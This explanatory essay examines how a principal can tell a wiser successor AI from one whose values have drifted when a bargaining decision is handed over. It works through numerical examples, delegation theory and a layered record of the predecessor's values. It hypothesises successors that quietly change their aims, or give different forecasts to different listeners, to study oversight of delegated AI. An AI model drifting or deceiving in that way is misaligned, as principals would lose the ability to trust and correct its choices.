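# How to tell a wiser successor AI from one whose values have drifted

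## Why a wiser successor and a changed one can look the same

An AI system that bargains on someone's behalf may face an important and final choice, such as how large a share to demand or which promise to make binding. It can choose at once or leave the choice to a later, more capable system. The earlier system is the *predecessor* and the later one is the *successor*. The *principal* is the person, group or system for whom they act, and whose values determine whether the choice is good or bad. The *counterpart* is the agent on the other side of the bargain. A *handover* gives the successor full or partial authority over the choice.

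The hope behind a handover is that the successor will be *wiser*, meaning better at choosing by the principal's own standards, including standards the principal would adopt for good reasons. The risk is *value drift*, a change in what a system ultimately aims at, or in how it weighs its aims, for which there are no reasons the principal would accept. A wiser successor will sometimes choose differently from its predecessor, since otherwise the handover would gain nothing, but so will one whose values have drifted. The principal therefore can't tell which has happened from the difference alone.

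### The race to commit first

Much of the case for leaving a bargaining choice to a later system is that agents face pressure to make it too early. A *commitment* is a binding limit that an agent places on its own later choices to influence how others act. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have a similar incentive to commit first in bargaining generally. They give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in, so those who commit first can influence what those who commit later do. All of them would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early.

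In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution (the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains) as bullying. The other sets the threshold at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes gains proportional to the most that each side could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and become locked into all-out war over a difference that neither had examined. Kokotajlo offered the argument tentatively and was not certain that the problem is large. He took it more seriously with AI than with people because a machine may be able to bind itself simply by altering its code.

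A predecessor can cause the same kind of clash on its successor's behalf. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes an alternative in which an agent makes a partial commitment early, for instance by delegating its remaining decisions to a successor, and puts off the full commitment until it has learned or thought more.

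Waiting can weaken an agent's bargaining position or rule out a good deal. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, says that a counterpart may demand more from an agent that looks before it commits, since looking first suggests a readiness to give way. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, though it grants that many people want lasting agreements to wait for more knowledge and reflection. Two parties who do not know which of them will come out ahead may both gain from a promise to share, but once they know, the stronger one has little reason to sign. A handover is therefore worth considering only where the successor's better judgment is likely to be worth the delay.

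### Three ways of choosing

Better judgment could include a better *decision theory*, an account of what makes a choice rational given beliefs and values. Two agents with the same aims and information can choose differently because they follow different decision theories, and philosophers still dispute which theory is right.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what the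 opaque box holds, and taking both yields a thousand dollars more in either case.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had chosen it. Suppose two isolated players think alike and know it. Each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. EDT recommends cooperating, because one player's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's, while causal decision theory (CDT) recommends refusing, because neither player's choice affects the other's.

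An *updateless* agent follows the plan that looked best in advance, even after learning things that would favour departing from it. In an example from LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals a small amount anyway. Carrying out the threat now would only leave Alice worse off, so causal decision theory (CDT) advises her to let it go. An updateless Alice carries it out if a policy of keeping such threats looked worthwhile beforehand because it would deter most thieves.

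### Wisdom and skill at winning

Waiting for a successor makes sense only if it will have better judgment, which takes more than skill at achieving its goals. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom by its function, as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques can't handle. A problem can be intractable because it involves conflicting values with no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation is far beyond past experience. A final bargain with an unfamiliar counterpart could be intractable in all three ways.

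On this account, wise agents use two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies supply candidate answers, and include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal tools like risk scores. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking the result for signs that a strategy has failed. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist consulting a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. A bargaining system with the same habit would detect when its forecasts were based on experience with counterparts unlike the current one, and would lower its confidence or look for better evidence.

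A record of profitable bargains is limited evidence of how an agent chooses, or of how it would do in a bargain it can't repeat. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, several large language models and customised Bayesian agents (programs that revise probabilities as evidence arrives) in multi-player bargaining games under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents extracted the most surplus, using aggressive proposals that the other players frequently rejected. That works when there is always another proposal to make, but in a single irreversible bargain, one rejection may end the negotiation. People and language models earned comparable surpluses through different trading strategies, so similar results can also come from different ways of choosing.

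Johnson and colleagues also warn that if training rewards only a system's outputs, the system may please a human judge for the wrong reasons, copying a wise person's decisions without the reasoning behind them. They add that most models of human wisdom treat concern for others and the common good as central. People with wiser metacognition do show more of that concern, but Johnson and colleagues can only speculate about whether a wise AI would share it, and they allow that AI wisdom might differ sharply from human wisdom. Their account describes how a good chooser works but leaves open whether the chooser's standards are those of a particular principal, so the definition of "wiser" used here refers explicitly to the principal's standards.

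### The 60-or-45 example

A small bargain shows how a wiser successor and one whose values have drifted can act the same way. Two systems, the principal's and a counterpart, have 100 units to divide. Each names a share for itself, once, without seeing the other's number. If the two shares add up to no more than 100, the principal's system gets what it named and the counterpart gets the rest. Otherwise, both get nothing.

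The predecessor thinks a demand for 60 units would succeed with probability 0.8 and a demand for 45 with probability 0.95. It expects the principal to get 0.8 × 60 = 48 units from the first and 0.95 × 45 = 42.75 from the second. Because it cares only about the principal's share, it would name 60. It hands the choice to its successor, which names 45. By the predecessor's figures, this lowers the expected share by 5.25 units. At least four different changes could explain the successor's choice.

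The successor may want exactly what the predecessor wanted but think that demanding 60 is riskier. If *p* is its probability that 60 succeeds, and it keeps 0.95 for 45, then 45 is the better demand whenever 60*p* is less than 42.75, or *p* is below 0.7125. Greater confidence in 45 could not explain the choice by itself, since even a certain 45 is worth less than the 48 expected from demanding 60 at the predecessor's probability of 0.8. The successor's lower *p* may or may not be more accurate. If the true chance is 0.6, demanding 60 is worth only 36, and the successor's choice gains the principal 6.75 units in expectation. If the predecessor's 0.8 was right, the choice loses 5.25 units in expectation. Evidence of *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, would help here, but one demand supplies none.

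Suppose the successor cares about the counterpart and values each unit the counterpart gets as much as *w* units of its own. A successful demand for 60 leaves the counterpart 40, and one for 45 leaves it 55. With the predecessor's probabilities of success, demanding 60 has an expected value of 0.8(60 + 40*w*) = 48 + 32*w*, and demanding 45 has an expected value of 0.95(45 + 55*w*) = 42.75 + 52.25*w*. The successor prefers to demand 45 once *w* exceeds 5.25/20.25, or about 0.26.

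The successor may count a failed bargain as a loss of *L* rather than as zero. Demanding 60 fails one time in five, so it is worth 48 − 0.2*L* on average. Demanding 45 fails one time in twenty, so it is worth 42.75 − 0.05*L*. The smaller demand is better when *L* is greater than 35.

**A counterpart that thinks alike.** The successor may reason as EDT recommends and suspect that the counterpart resembles it. If both named 60, both would get nothing, and if both named 45, each would get 45. Let *q* be the probability that the counterpart names the same number as the successor, and suppose the predecessor's odds apply otherwise. Then 60 is worth 48(1 − *q*) and 45 is worth 42.75(1 − *q*) + 45*q*, so 45 is the better demand once *q* exceeds about 0.104. A successor that followed CDT would treat the counterpart's number as beyond its influence, so it would not count its own choice of 60 as evidence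 that the counterpart will also name 60. The suspicion might be unfounded because, as DiGiovanni notes, two agents can hold the same decision theory and still model a problem differently or attend to different evidence.

The following figures put one illustrative value on each change and leave everything else as the predecessor had it.

| What has changed in the successor | Value of naming 60 | Value of naming 45 |
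|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.00 | 42.75 |
| It gives 60 a 0.65 chance | 39.00 | 42.75 |
| It counts the counterpart's gain at 0.4 | 60.80 | 63.65 |
| It counts a breakdown as an extra loss of 50 | 38.00 | 40.25 |
| It sees a 0.2 chance that the counterpart mirrors it | 38.40 | 43.20 |

Smaller changes can also combine. Setting the mirroring argument aside, the successor prefers 45 whenever

*p*(60 + 40*w* + *L*) < 0.95(45 + 55*w* + *L*).

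A successor with *p* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.15 has not reached either turning point, yet it names 45 because it now values 60 at 49.5 and 45 at about 50.6. The difference is partly in its forecast and partly in its priorities. The principal observes only one act, which gives one inequality in three unknowns, and many combinations of the unknowns satisfy it.

Agreement with the predecessor is also not a reliable sign that the successor's values are unchanged. Suppose the successor now counts the counterpart's gain at half its own but has also raised its estimate for 60 to 0.9. Naming 60 is then worth 72 to it and naming 45 about 68.9, so it names 60, as the predecessor would have done, even though its priorities have changed a lot.

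### Choices reveal beliefs and values only together

Economists know this difficulty from experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, imagines six types of proposer, who combine two sets of preferences with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $100 to divide, proposers who care only about their own money offer $25, $50 or $50, depending on what they believe. Those who care equally about both payoffs offer $50, $50 or about $67. Four of the six types therefore offer $50, and under one of the beliefs the selfish and fair-minded proposers make the same offer. Experimenters can infer a combination of beliefs and preferences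 from the offer, but not either one separately.

The problem also arises when real people bargain. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) ran the ultimatum game for 10 euros with members of a representative Dutch panel, and asked the proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. They used the answers to fit a statistical model of preferences and beliefs. When they simulated four groups of men outside the labour force, all four made mostly near-equal offers. Young, highly educated men seemed to do so strategically, because they thought lower offers were less likely to be accepted, while older and less educated men seemed to do so because they disliked inequality.

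Bellemare and colleagues then tried a version of the model that ignored the survey answers and assumed that proposers forecast acceptance correctly. For a dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, it predicted that about 67% of proposers would give nothing and almost none would give 450 of the 1,000 points. In fact 450 was the most common gift. The wrong assumption about proposers' beliefs had distorted the estimate of their values. A principal who assumes that the successor still gives 60 a 0.8 chance could likewise mistake a changed forecast for generosity or fear of conflict. Beliefs and values may also vary together, since the Dutch proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance tended to mind less about ending up with the smaller share. Measuring beliefs does not fully solve the problem, because proposers gave different probabilities when asked about rejection instead of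 acceptance. Separating the explanations takes questions and experiments that change one factor at a time.

Even if we could fully separate a successor's beliefs from its values, we still might not know whether it had become wiser, because some changes of priority are improvements. The extra loss *L* could reflect retaliation or a ruined relationship that the predecessor did not count, in which case the successor is serving the principal's unchanged values better. It could also reflect a distaste for conflict that the successor picked up in training and the principal does not share. Concern for the counterpart is just as ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when partners meet repeatedly, or third parties care about reputation, putting the common good first may be the most effective course even for a self-interested party. A principal might also decide, on reflection, that the counterpart's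 interests deserve some weight for their own sake.

For this reason, a rule that the successor must keep the predecessor's priorities exactly would exclude some of what the principal hoped to gain. Johnson and colleagues warn that aligning AI to current values risks treating those values as the right ones and stalling later moral progress. The opposite rule, that whatever a more capable system comes to value must be an improvement, would not protect the principal. A standard between these rules is *endorsement on reflection*, which means accepting a change after considering the reasons for it and the objections to it under fair conditions. Under this standard, a successor that counts the counterpart's gain at 0.3 would be wiser if its principal would accept the reasons for doing so, and would have drifted if not. It names 45 in both cases. How much the drift would matter depends on its size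 and on how much better the successor's forecasts have become.

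## How much drift the gain in judgment can outweigh

To weigh better forecasts against changed values, the principal has to express both in the same units. Suppose each bargain has a *best demand*, the share an agent would name if it knew everything it could about the counterpart and applied the principal's values exactly. The predecessor and the successor will each miss it, and the principal needs to know how much it loses from a miss of a given size.

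### A rule for squared losses

In the 60-or-45 example, the predecessor's chance of success is 0.8 if it demands 60 and 0.95 if it demands 45. If the chance changes linearly with the demand, each extra unit lowers it by one percentage point, and demanding *d* units has an expected value of *d*(1.4 − 0.01*d*), which equals 49 − 0.01(*d* − 70)². The best demand would then be 70, and the loss from any other demand grows with the square of its distance from 70, so 60 loses 1 unit and 45 loses 6.25. The line can't continue below 40, where success is already certain, but most smooth curves are roughly quadratic near their peak.

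An agent's miss in a bargain is the sum of a systematic part and a random part. The systematic part is its *bias*, *b*, which is how far its demands are, on average over many similar bargains, above or below the best demand. Bad forecasting can also cause bias, but for simplicity we assume all of the successor's bias comes from value drift. The random part, *e*, averages zero. Its typical size is the standard error, σ, and σ² is the error variance. The squared miss in one bargain is (*b* + *e*)² = *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages zero, so the expected squared miss is *b*² + σ².

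Suppose the predecessor has no bias and a standard error of 15 units, while the successor has a bias of *b* and a standard error of 5. The expected squared error is 15² = 225 if the predecessor decides now and 25 + *b*² if it hands over. Handing over is better only if *b*² is less than 200, or a bias below about 14.1 units. If each squared unit of error reduces expected share by 0.01 units, deciding now reduces it by 2.25 units and handing over to an unbiased successor reduces it by 0.25.

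Even perfect forecasting would not raise this limit much. A successor with no random error could have a bias of at most 15, the predecessor's own standard error, so no gain in judgment can outweigh more drift than that. The better the predecessor already forecasts, the less drift a gain in judgment can outweigh. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than merely taking its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

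Delay lowers the limit on the successor's bias. If waiting does as much harm as a 10-unit miss, the principal must subtract 100 from the 200, and the limit falls to 10. The limit is higher if the predecessor is also biased. If the predecessor's demands are on average 10 units from the ones the principal would endorse on reflection, the loss from deciding now is 325, and the successor's bias can be as high as 17.3. The principal therefore has to measure bias from the demand it would endorse on reflection, not from the predecessor's usual demands, or it will count the correction of an old mistake as drift.

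The principal will rarely know *b*, so the expected loss depends on the average of *b*². The average of *b* can mislead. For example, a successor that is equally likely to demand 20 units too much or 20 too little has no bias on average, but its expected loss is 425. Suppose instead that its values have either held, giving a bias of 0, or drifted, giving a bias of 40. The expected loss from handing over is then 25 plus 1,600 times the chance of drift, which is less than 225 only if that chance is below 12.5%.

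More generally, let *G* be what the principal gains from handing over if the successor's values have held, and *H* what it loses if they have drifted. Handing over is the better choice when the chance of drift is below *G*/(*G* + *H*). Here *G* is 225 − 25 = 200 and *H* is 1,625 − 225 = 1,400, so the threshold is again 12.5%. This rule does not depend on squared losses, so it still works when large misses do much more harm than squaring implies.

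### When a large miss is irreversible

Under squared loss, a 40-unit miss is 16 times as bad as a 10-unit miss. In a final bargain the ratio could be much higher, because there is no later round in which to repair the damage. The following figures compare squared loss with two rules that penalize large misses more heavily, assuming that random errors follow a normal distribution.

| How the loss grows | Largest certain bias worth accepting | Largest acceptable chance of a 40-unit drift |
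|---|---|---|
| With the square of the miss | 14.1 | 12.5% |
| With the fourth power of the miss | 17.9 | 5.4% |
| With the square, plus 10,000 for any miss over 30 units | 20.2 | 5.8% |

When large misses are penalized harshly, the acceptable chance of a large drift falls by more than half, but the acceptable size of a bias that is certain to be present rises. With a standard error of 15, the predecessor misses by more than 30 units in about 4.6% of bargains, and under the harsh penalty those rare misses make up much of its expected loss. A successor with a consistent 15-unit bias almost never misses by that much, while one with a 40-unit bias does so about 98% of the time.

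As the penalty for missing by more than 30 units grows, the acceptable chance of drift falls towards about 4.7%, where the successor is as likely to cause a disaster as the predecessor. It stops there only because the predecessor sometimes causes disasters too. If the predecessor's errors had the same variance but never exceeded 30 units, the 10,000-point penalty would lower the threshold to about 1.8%, and heavier penalties would push it towards zero. A principal using this argument to justify handing over needs evidence about the predecessor's worst errors as well as its typical ones.

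The direction of the drift can matter as much as its size. Suppose the extra 10,000 applies only to demands more than 30 units too high, because only those make the bargain collapse. The principal can then accept a 26.7% chance that the successor has come to demand 40 units too little, but only a 3.8% chance that it has come to demand 40 too much. The difference would shrink or reverse if the principal needed some minimum share to survive.

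### Delegating one kind of decision or every kind

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of the same trade-off. It treats delegation to an AI as a decision the principal makes under uncertainty about the agent's accuracy, its value alignment and its *reach*, meaning the range of problems and options open to it. The results differ sharply depending on whether the principal would delegate any decision at all or only decisions of a particular kind.

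They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. For this case they use a condition called *total trust*, from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. You totally trust an expert if, on learning that its estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate becomes at least that number. In symbols, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

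E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is your own expectation. If the predecessor totally trusts the successor and learns only that the successor gives a demand for 60 at least a 0.7 chance, the predecessor must also give it at least 0.7. The same must hold for every other quantity the two could estimate. Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect to do at least as well by letting it make any decision for you, using its beliefs and your values, as by choosing for yourself.

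A bet shows what the condition rules out. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely, and you win 1 for picking the true one and lose 1 for picking the false one. Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent that would give the true possibility a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which possibility is true. That agent always bets correctly, so you win 1 by delegating to it, compared with an average of 0 if you choose yourself. An expert in Dorst and colleagues' paper always gives the true possibility a probability of 0.2, so it always picks the false one and you lose 1 by delegating to it.

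When values may also differ, Herrmann and colleagues proved a stricter result. Suppose the principal would delegate every decision to the agent. Then whenever the principal would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer that act too. This leaves almost no room for misalignment. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. It also assumes a rich set of acts, so that for any two acts and any event, some third act matches one of them if the event happens and the other if it does not.

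The richness assumption makes the result so strict. If principal and agent would disagree about two acts in some circumstance, someone can construct a decision whose options differ only in that circumstance, and the agent will choose wrongly. Suppose a successor counts the counterpart's gain at 0.1 of its own, while the principal cares only about its own share. With the predecessor's forecasts, the successor values 60 at 51.2 and 45 at about 48, so it names 60, as the principal would wish. But it would also give up 1 unit so that the counterpart gains 20. However small the successor's concern for the counterpart, some such trade will go against the principal, so the principal can't rationally delegate *every* decision to it, although the principal can still delegate the choice between 60 and 45 without loss.

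The two findings are compatible because "every decision" includes decisions that would expose even the slightest disagreement, and a particular kind of decision may include none of those. Disagreement about beliefs works the same way. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will have to take or refuse a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent's probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the agent is badly underconfident, and would become certain of rain on hearing 0.6 and certain of no rain on hearing 0.4. For the principal, letting the agent decide is never worse than deciding without hearing the agent's probability, and at a price of 0.5 it is worth 0.25 on average instead of 0. Yet at a price of 0.9, the agent would refuse the bet even if its probability were 0.6, while the principal would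 take the bet on hearing that probability.

Total trust can also be limited to a subject. The LessWrong post *local trust*, based on Dorst and colleagues' work, describes a forecaster whose probabilities you would use for any bet on rain, even though hearing her say "75%" would leave your own estimate at only 70%. For a single quantity, Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They conjectured, without a full proof, that it is also equivalent to preferring that the expert make all decisions that depend on one question. In either case, a principal can trust the successor's estimate of what a counterpart will accept without trusting the successor's judgment about which agreements are fair.

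### A box that may hold a loss

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice, the principal, can open it and receive what it holds, or leave it and receive nothing. Opening is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2.00 on average, so she opens it if she decides alone. Bob, her possible delegate, first looks into another box and learns one value that Alice's box does not hold. He then compares the average of the two remaining values with zero.

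If Bob shares Alice's values, his information raises her average payoff to 14/6, or about 2.33. In the version with drift, Bob's payoff from opening the box changes by either +4 or −3, with equal probability. The change has to apply only to opening, because adding the same amount to both options would never affect his choice. Its effect depends on which value he has ruled out, and he is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three.

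| Value Bob has ruled out | Average of the other two | Bob shares Alice's values | Opening gives him 4 more | Opening gives him 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it |
| 8 | −1.0 | Leaves it | Opens | Leaves it |
| Alice's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The eager Bob always opens the box, as Alice would have done without him, so his information doesn't help her. The reluctant Bob leaves the box too often and does worse than she would. Alice's average payoff across both versions is 23/12, or about 1.92. Bob's better information adds 0.33 to her payoff and the change in his values subtracts 0.42, so she does slightly better by deciding alone.

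An arithmetic error makes the margin in the paper much too large. Herrmann and colleagues score each rule by subtracting its correct decisions from its errors, weighted by the amounts at stake, so lower is better. In their table of twelve equally likely cases, Bob's correct decisions are worth 43 in total, but the printed sum is 32. With the right sum, Bob's score is about −1.83 (−22/12) instead of −0.92. Alice's score of −2.00 is still lower, so their conclusion stands. The conference version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), has the same error.

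The example also shows that some drift does no harm. Bob chooses as an aligned agent would as long as his extra reward for opening is less than 1 or his extra penalty is less than 1.5. Alice's payoff drops suddenly just past either limit, whereas under squared loss even a small bias does a little harm, and the harm grows smoothly. Choosing between a few fixed options, like 60 or 45, is more like the box example, while choosing any number on a scale is more like squared loss.

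The acceptable chance of drift depends on what the drifted agent would do. If the drifted Bob is the reluctant version, Alice gains 0.33 by delegating when Bob shares her values and loses 0.17 when he has drifted, so she should delegate as long as the chance of drift is below two thirds. If the drifted Bob would never open the box, she loses the full 2.00, and the chance of drift must be below one in seven.

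In another of their examples, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. Opening it loses 12.5 on average, so Alice leaves it shut. Bob again rules out one value, but he weighs each gain or loss by its square root, so losing 400 counts as only −20 to him. Going by their table of his choices, he earns Alice about 22.9 on average, compared with 29.2 from an informed agent who shares her values and 0 from acting alone. His different attitude to money removes only part of the benefit. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should still delegate if Bob charges a $50 fee, but that is more than twice what he earns her. Even if she paid it only when he opened the box, she would average about −2.1. A fixed loss from handing over, such as a good offer lapsing during the delay, can likewise cancel a gain that drift would have left mostly intact.

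### Reach: larger gains and larger losses

So far the predecessor and the successor have faced the same bargain. A more capable successor will also meet bargains its predecessor could not have entered, because it can negotiate with more parties, verify more promises or bind itself more credibly. Herrmann and colleagues mention high-stakes automated negotiation and sophisticated manipulation as things that might be within an AI's reach but would not be within a human's.

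The paper isolates the effect of having better options with an example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who have identical beliefs and values. Alice is equally likely to meet any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She refuses the last and gets 0 instead, so her average is about 0.67. Bob is equally likely to meet any of five boxes, which are the same three and two others worth 2.5 and 5. He also refuses the box worth −1.67, and his average is 1.90. Alice therefore does better by delegating to Bob, even though his judgment is no better than hers. If the worst option open to Bob is better for Alice than the best option open to her, she gains by delegating even if he tries to harm her.

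A successor that can strike bigger deals may also be able to strike much worse ones, so the principal can't decide from this greater reach alone whether to be more or less willing to hand over. In the squared-loss example, an undrifted successor gained the principal 2 units of expected share, and one with a 40-unit bias lost it 14. If greater reach raises the gain to 20 units and the loss only to 60, the highest acceptable chance of drift doubles from 12.5% to 25%. If the loss instead rises to 400, because the successor can now pledge everything the principal owns, that threshold falls to about 4.8%.

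A successor's greater reach can be a reason not to hand over to it, even if it is perfectly aligned. Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal may prefer an agent's decision on every problem and still decline to delegate, if delegating means facing worse problems. For example, a system that can make binding threats might attract counterparts that prepare threats of their own. The principal therefore has to compare the bargains that the successor and the predecessor would each be likely to face, as well as how well each would handle them.

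### Where the assumptions may fail

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, have stable preferences and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. They grant that AI systems based on neural networks may not meet these assumptions, since their preferences may be circular or change with context. They think the results are still informative, because if broad delegation is hard to justify with orderly and transparent agents, it will be harder with disorderly and opaque ones. That is a good reason to keep the warning against delegating everything, but it doesn't support the more hopeful finding about particular kinds of decision, which relies on predicting how the agent will act. For example, a successor with context-dependent preferences might have a bias of 5 in every bargain the principal has seen and a bias of 40 in the one that matters most.

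Their model also assumes that the probability of each state of the world is the same whichever act the agent chooses. This leaves out a successor that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and treats its own choice as evidence of what its counterpart will choose. Such a successor could have the same beliefs and aims as a principal that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and still choose differently. An analysis that considers only beliefs and values would have to classify that difference as an error or as drift, when it might be neither.

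The squared-loss rule also assumes, for simplicity, that the successor's accuracy and bias vary independently. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), the principal and the agent want the same things but start with different beliefs, and the agent must spend resources to get information. The principal does best with an agent who is more uncertain than she is about the right course, because that agent investigates more thoroughly. But the same difference in starting beliefs can bias the final decision, so a principal who insisted on the smallest possible bias might get a less careful investigation. Accuracy and bias could also be linked in a way that hurts the principal, if the training that improves a successor's forecasts also changes its aims.

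The rule also assumes that random error is equally large whatever the agent demands. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that a surprising number of results about delegation depend on treating uncertainty as fixed across policies, while surprisingly few depend on the principal's dislike of risk. In bargaining, the assumption is doubtful. An agent that makes a familiar demand can draw on past responses to it, but one that proposes a new type of agreement has much less evidence. If the successor's better judgment leads it to make unusual proposals, its standard error of 5 from ordinary bargains will be too low.

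The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the principal can put a probability on drift. Tests of the successor can supply evidence, but if reasonable estimates run from 5% to 20%, the principal can't tell whether the risk is above or below a threshold of 12.5%. One alternative is to plan for the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that knows the range in which the best action lies but not how likely each action in it is to be best. The agent knows the best action exactly and prefers one that is higher by a fixed amount. If the principal must set a rule without randomising, it should delegate fully when this bias is at most half the width of the range, and otherwise fix the middle action itself. If the best demand could be anywhere from 20 to 80, that means accepting a bias of up to 30 units. This limit is higher than 14.1 because the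 alternative is worse here, as a demand fixed at 50 could miss by 30.

He and colleagues also found that randomising the limits on the agent's discretion gives a better guarantee than either full delegation or none. When the bias is half the range, the best such rule cuts the worst-case squared loss by about a third. The same rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias and plans as if the bias were that large. The principal then doesn't need a probability of drift, but it does need a credible upper limit. If it can't rule out drift of any size, full delegation gives it no worst-case guarantee. The principal can create a limit by restricting which demands the successor may make.

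## What to record before the handover

To measure how far a successor's values have moved, the principal needs a record of the predecessor's values. The principal and the predecessor have to write it before the handover, because the predecessor may not be running afterward and the successor's account of what its predecessor wanted could reflect changed priorities. The simplest record would be the predecessor's own answer, such as "name 60", but the handover is meant to improve on that answer.

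### Why a list of right answers won't work

Arbital's online reference entry *Vinge's Principle* explains why a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's exact moves, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict its move in every position, you could play at least as well by copying it. Likewise, a predecessor that could list the best demand against every counterpart could make the choice itself, and the principal would gain nothing by waiting. The predecessor can list answers to easy cases, and a successor that gets those wrong clearly has a fault. But a successor that gets them right may still go wrong on the hard case that prompted the handover.

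People can trust an agent without being able to predict its actions. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would play, but they understood how it searched through the possible ones. As the Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* explains, this gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. Vingean reflection means reasoning in this way about a system whose exact outputs you can't predict. Fallenstein and Soares argued, in a paper summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), that an agent has to think about its smarter successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail it would already be as smart as they are. Chess is an easier case than a final bargain, though, because a program can play thousands of games, and the outcome of a single bargain can't show whether the demand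 was a good bet.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term *robust delegation* for the wider problem of an agent building a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. The first agent may be unable to state its own goals exactly, and it wants a successor that can learn things the first agent doesn't know. The successor also has a hard task, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to helping a toddler whose picture of the world makes little sense, and who will seem to want almost anything if you set up the questions the right way. Similarly, a successor could find support for almost any demand in a vague record.

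Formal theory offers limited help. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so an agent that knows its successor will choose rationally also knows what it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant also describe agents that trust their future selves without reason. These agents may put off a task forever, because a later self can always do it. A predecessor that trusted its successors in this way could keep leaving a bargain to them until the offer lapsed.

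*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The paper sketches a proof that an updateless agent can trust its own later decisions while knowing only the rule behind them. The proof assumes that self-modification changes one response at a time and that an agent is never worse off merely because of how it reasons. The second assumption could fail if a counterpart studied the successor's reasoning. The agent must also estimate the value of its best choice as accurately as if it already knew which choice that was. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. These results support recording rules and standards instead of acts, but they don't show how to detect a change of values.

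### Four layers

A useful record lists separately each thing that could have changed the demand: the predecessor's facts and forecasts, its methods of reasoning, its decision theory, and its ultimate aims with their weights. The successor can make some changes freely, as long as it notes them. For others, it must first give reasons to a reviewer other than itself. Some changes should stop the handover and return authority over the bargain to the principal.

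| Layer | Allowed | Needs reasons | Stops the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and forecasts | Revising a probability on new evidence | Adding a new kind of counterpart, or changing a forecast without new evidence | Giving different forecasts of the same event to different listeners |
| Methods of reasoning | Applying the recorded methods faster or more exactly | Replacing a method, such as the rule for setting starting probabilities | Picking a method for the answer it gives |
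| Decision theory | Working out what the recorded theory implies in a new case | Adopting another theory | Making a new theory binding before anyone has reviewed it |
| Ultimate aims and weights | Finding new means to the recorded aims | Changing a weight, or restating an aim in new concepts | Changing an aim or weight for no reason that the principal's standards recognise |

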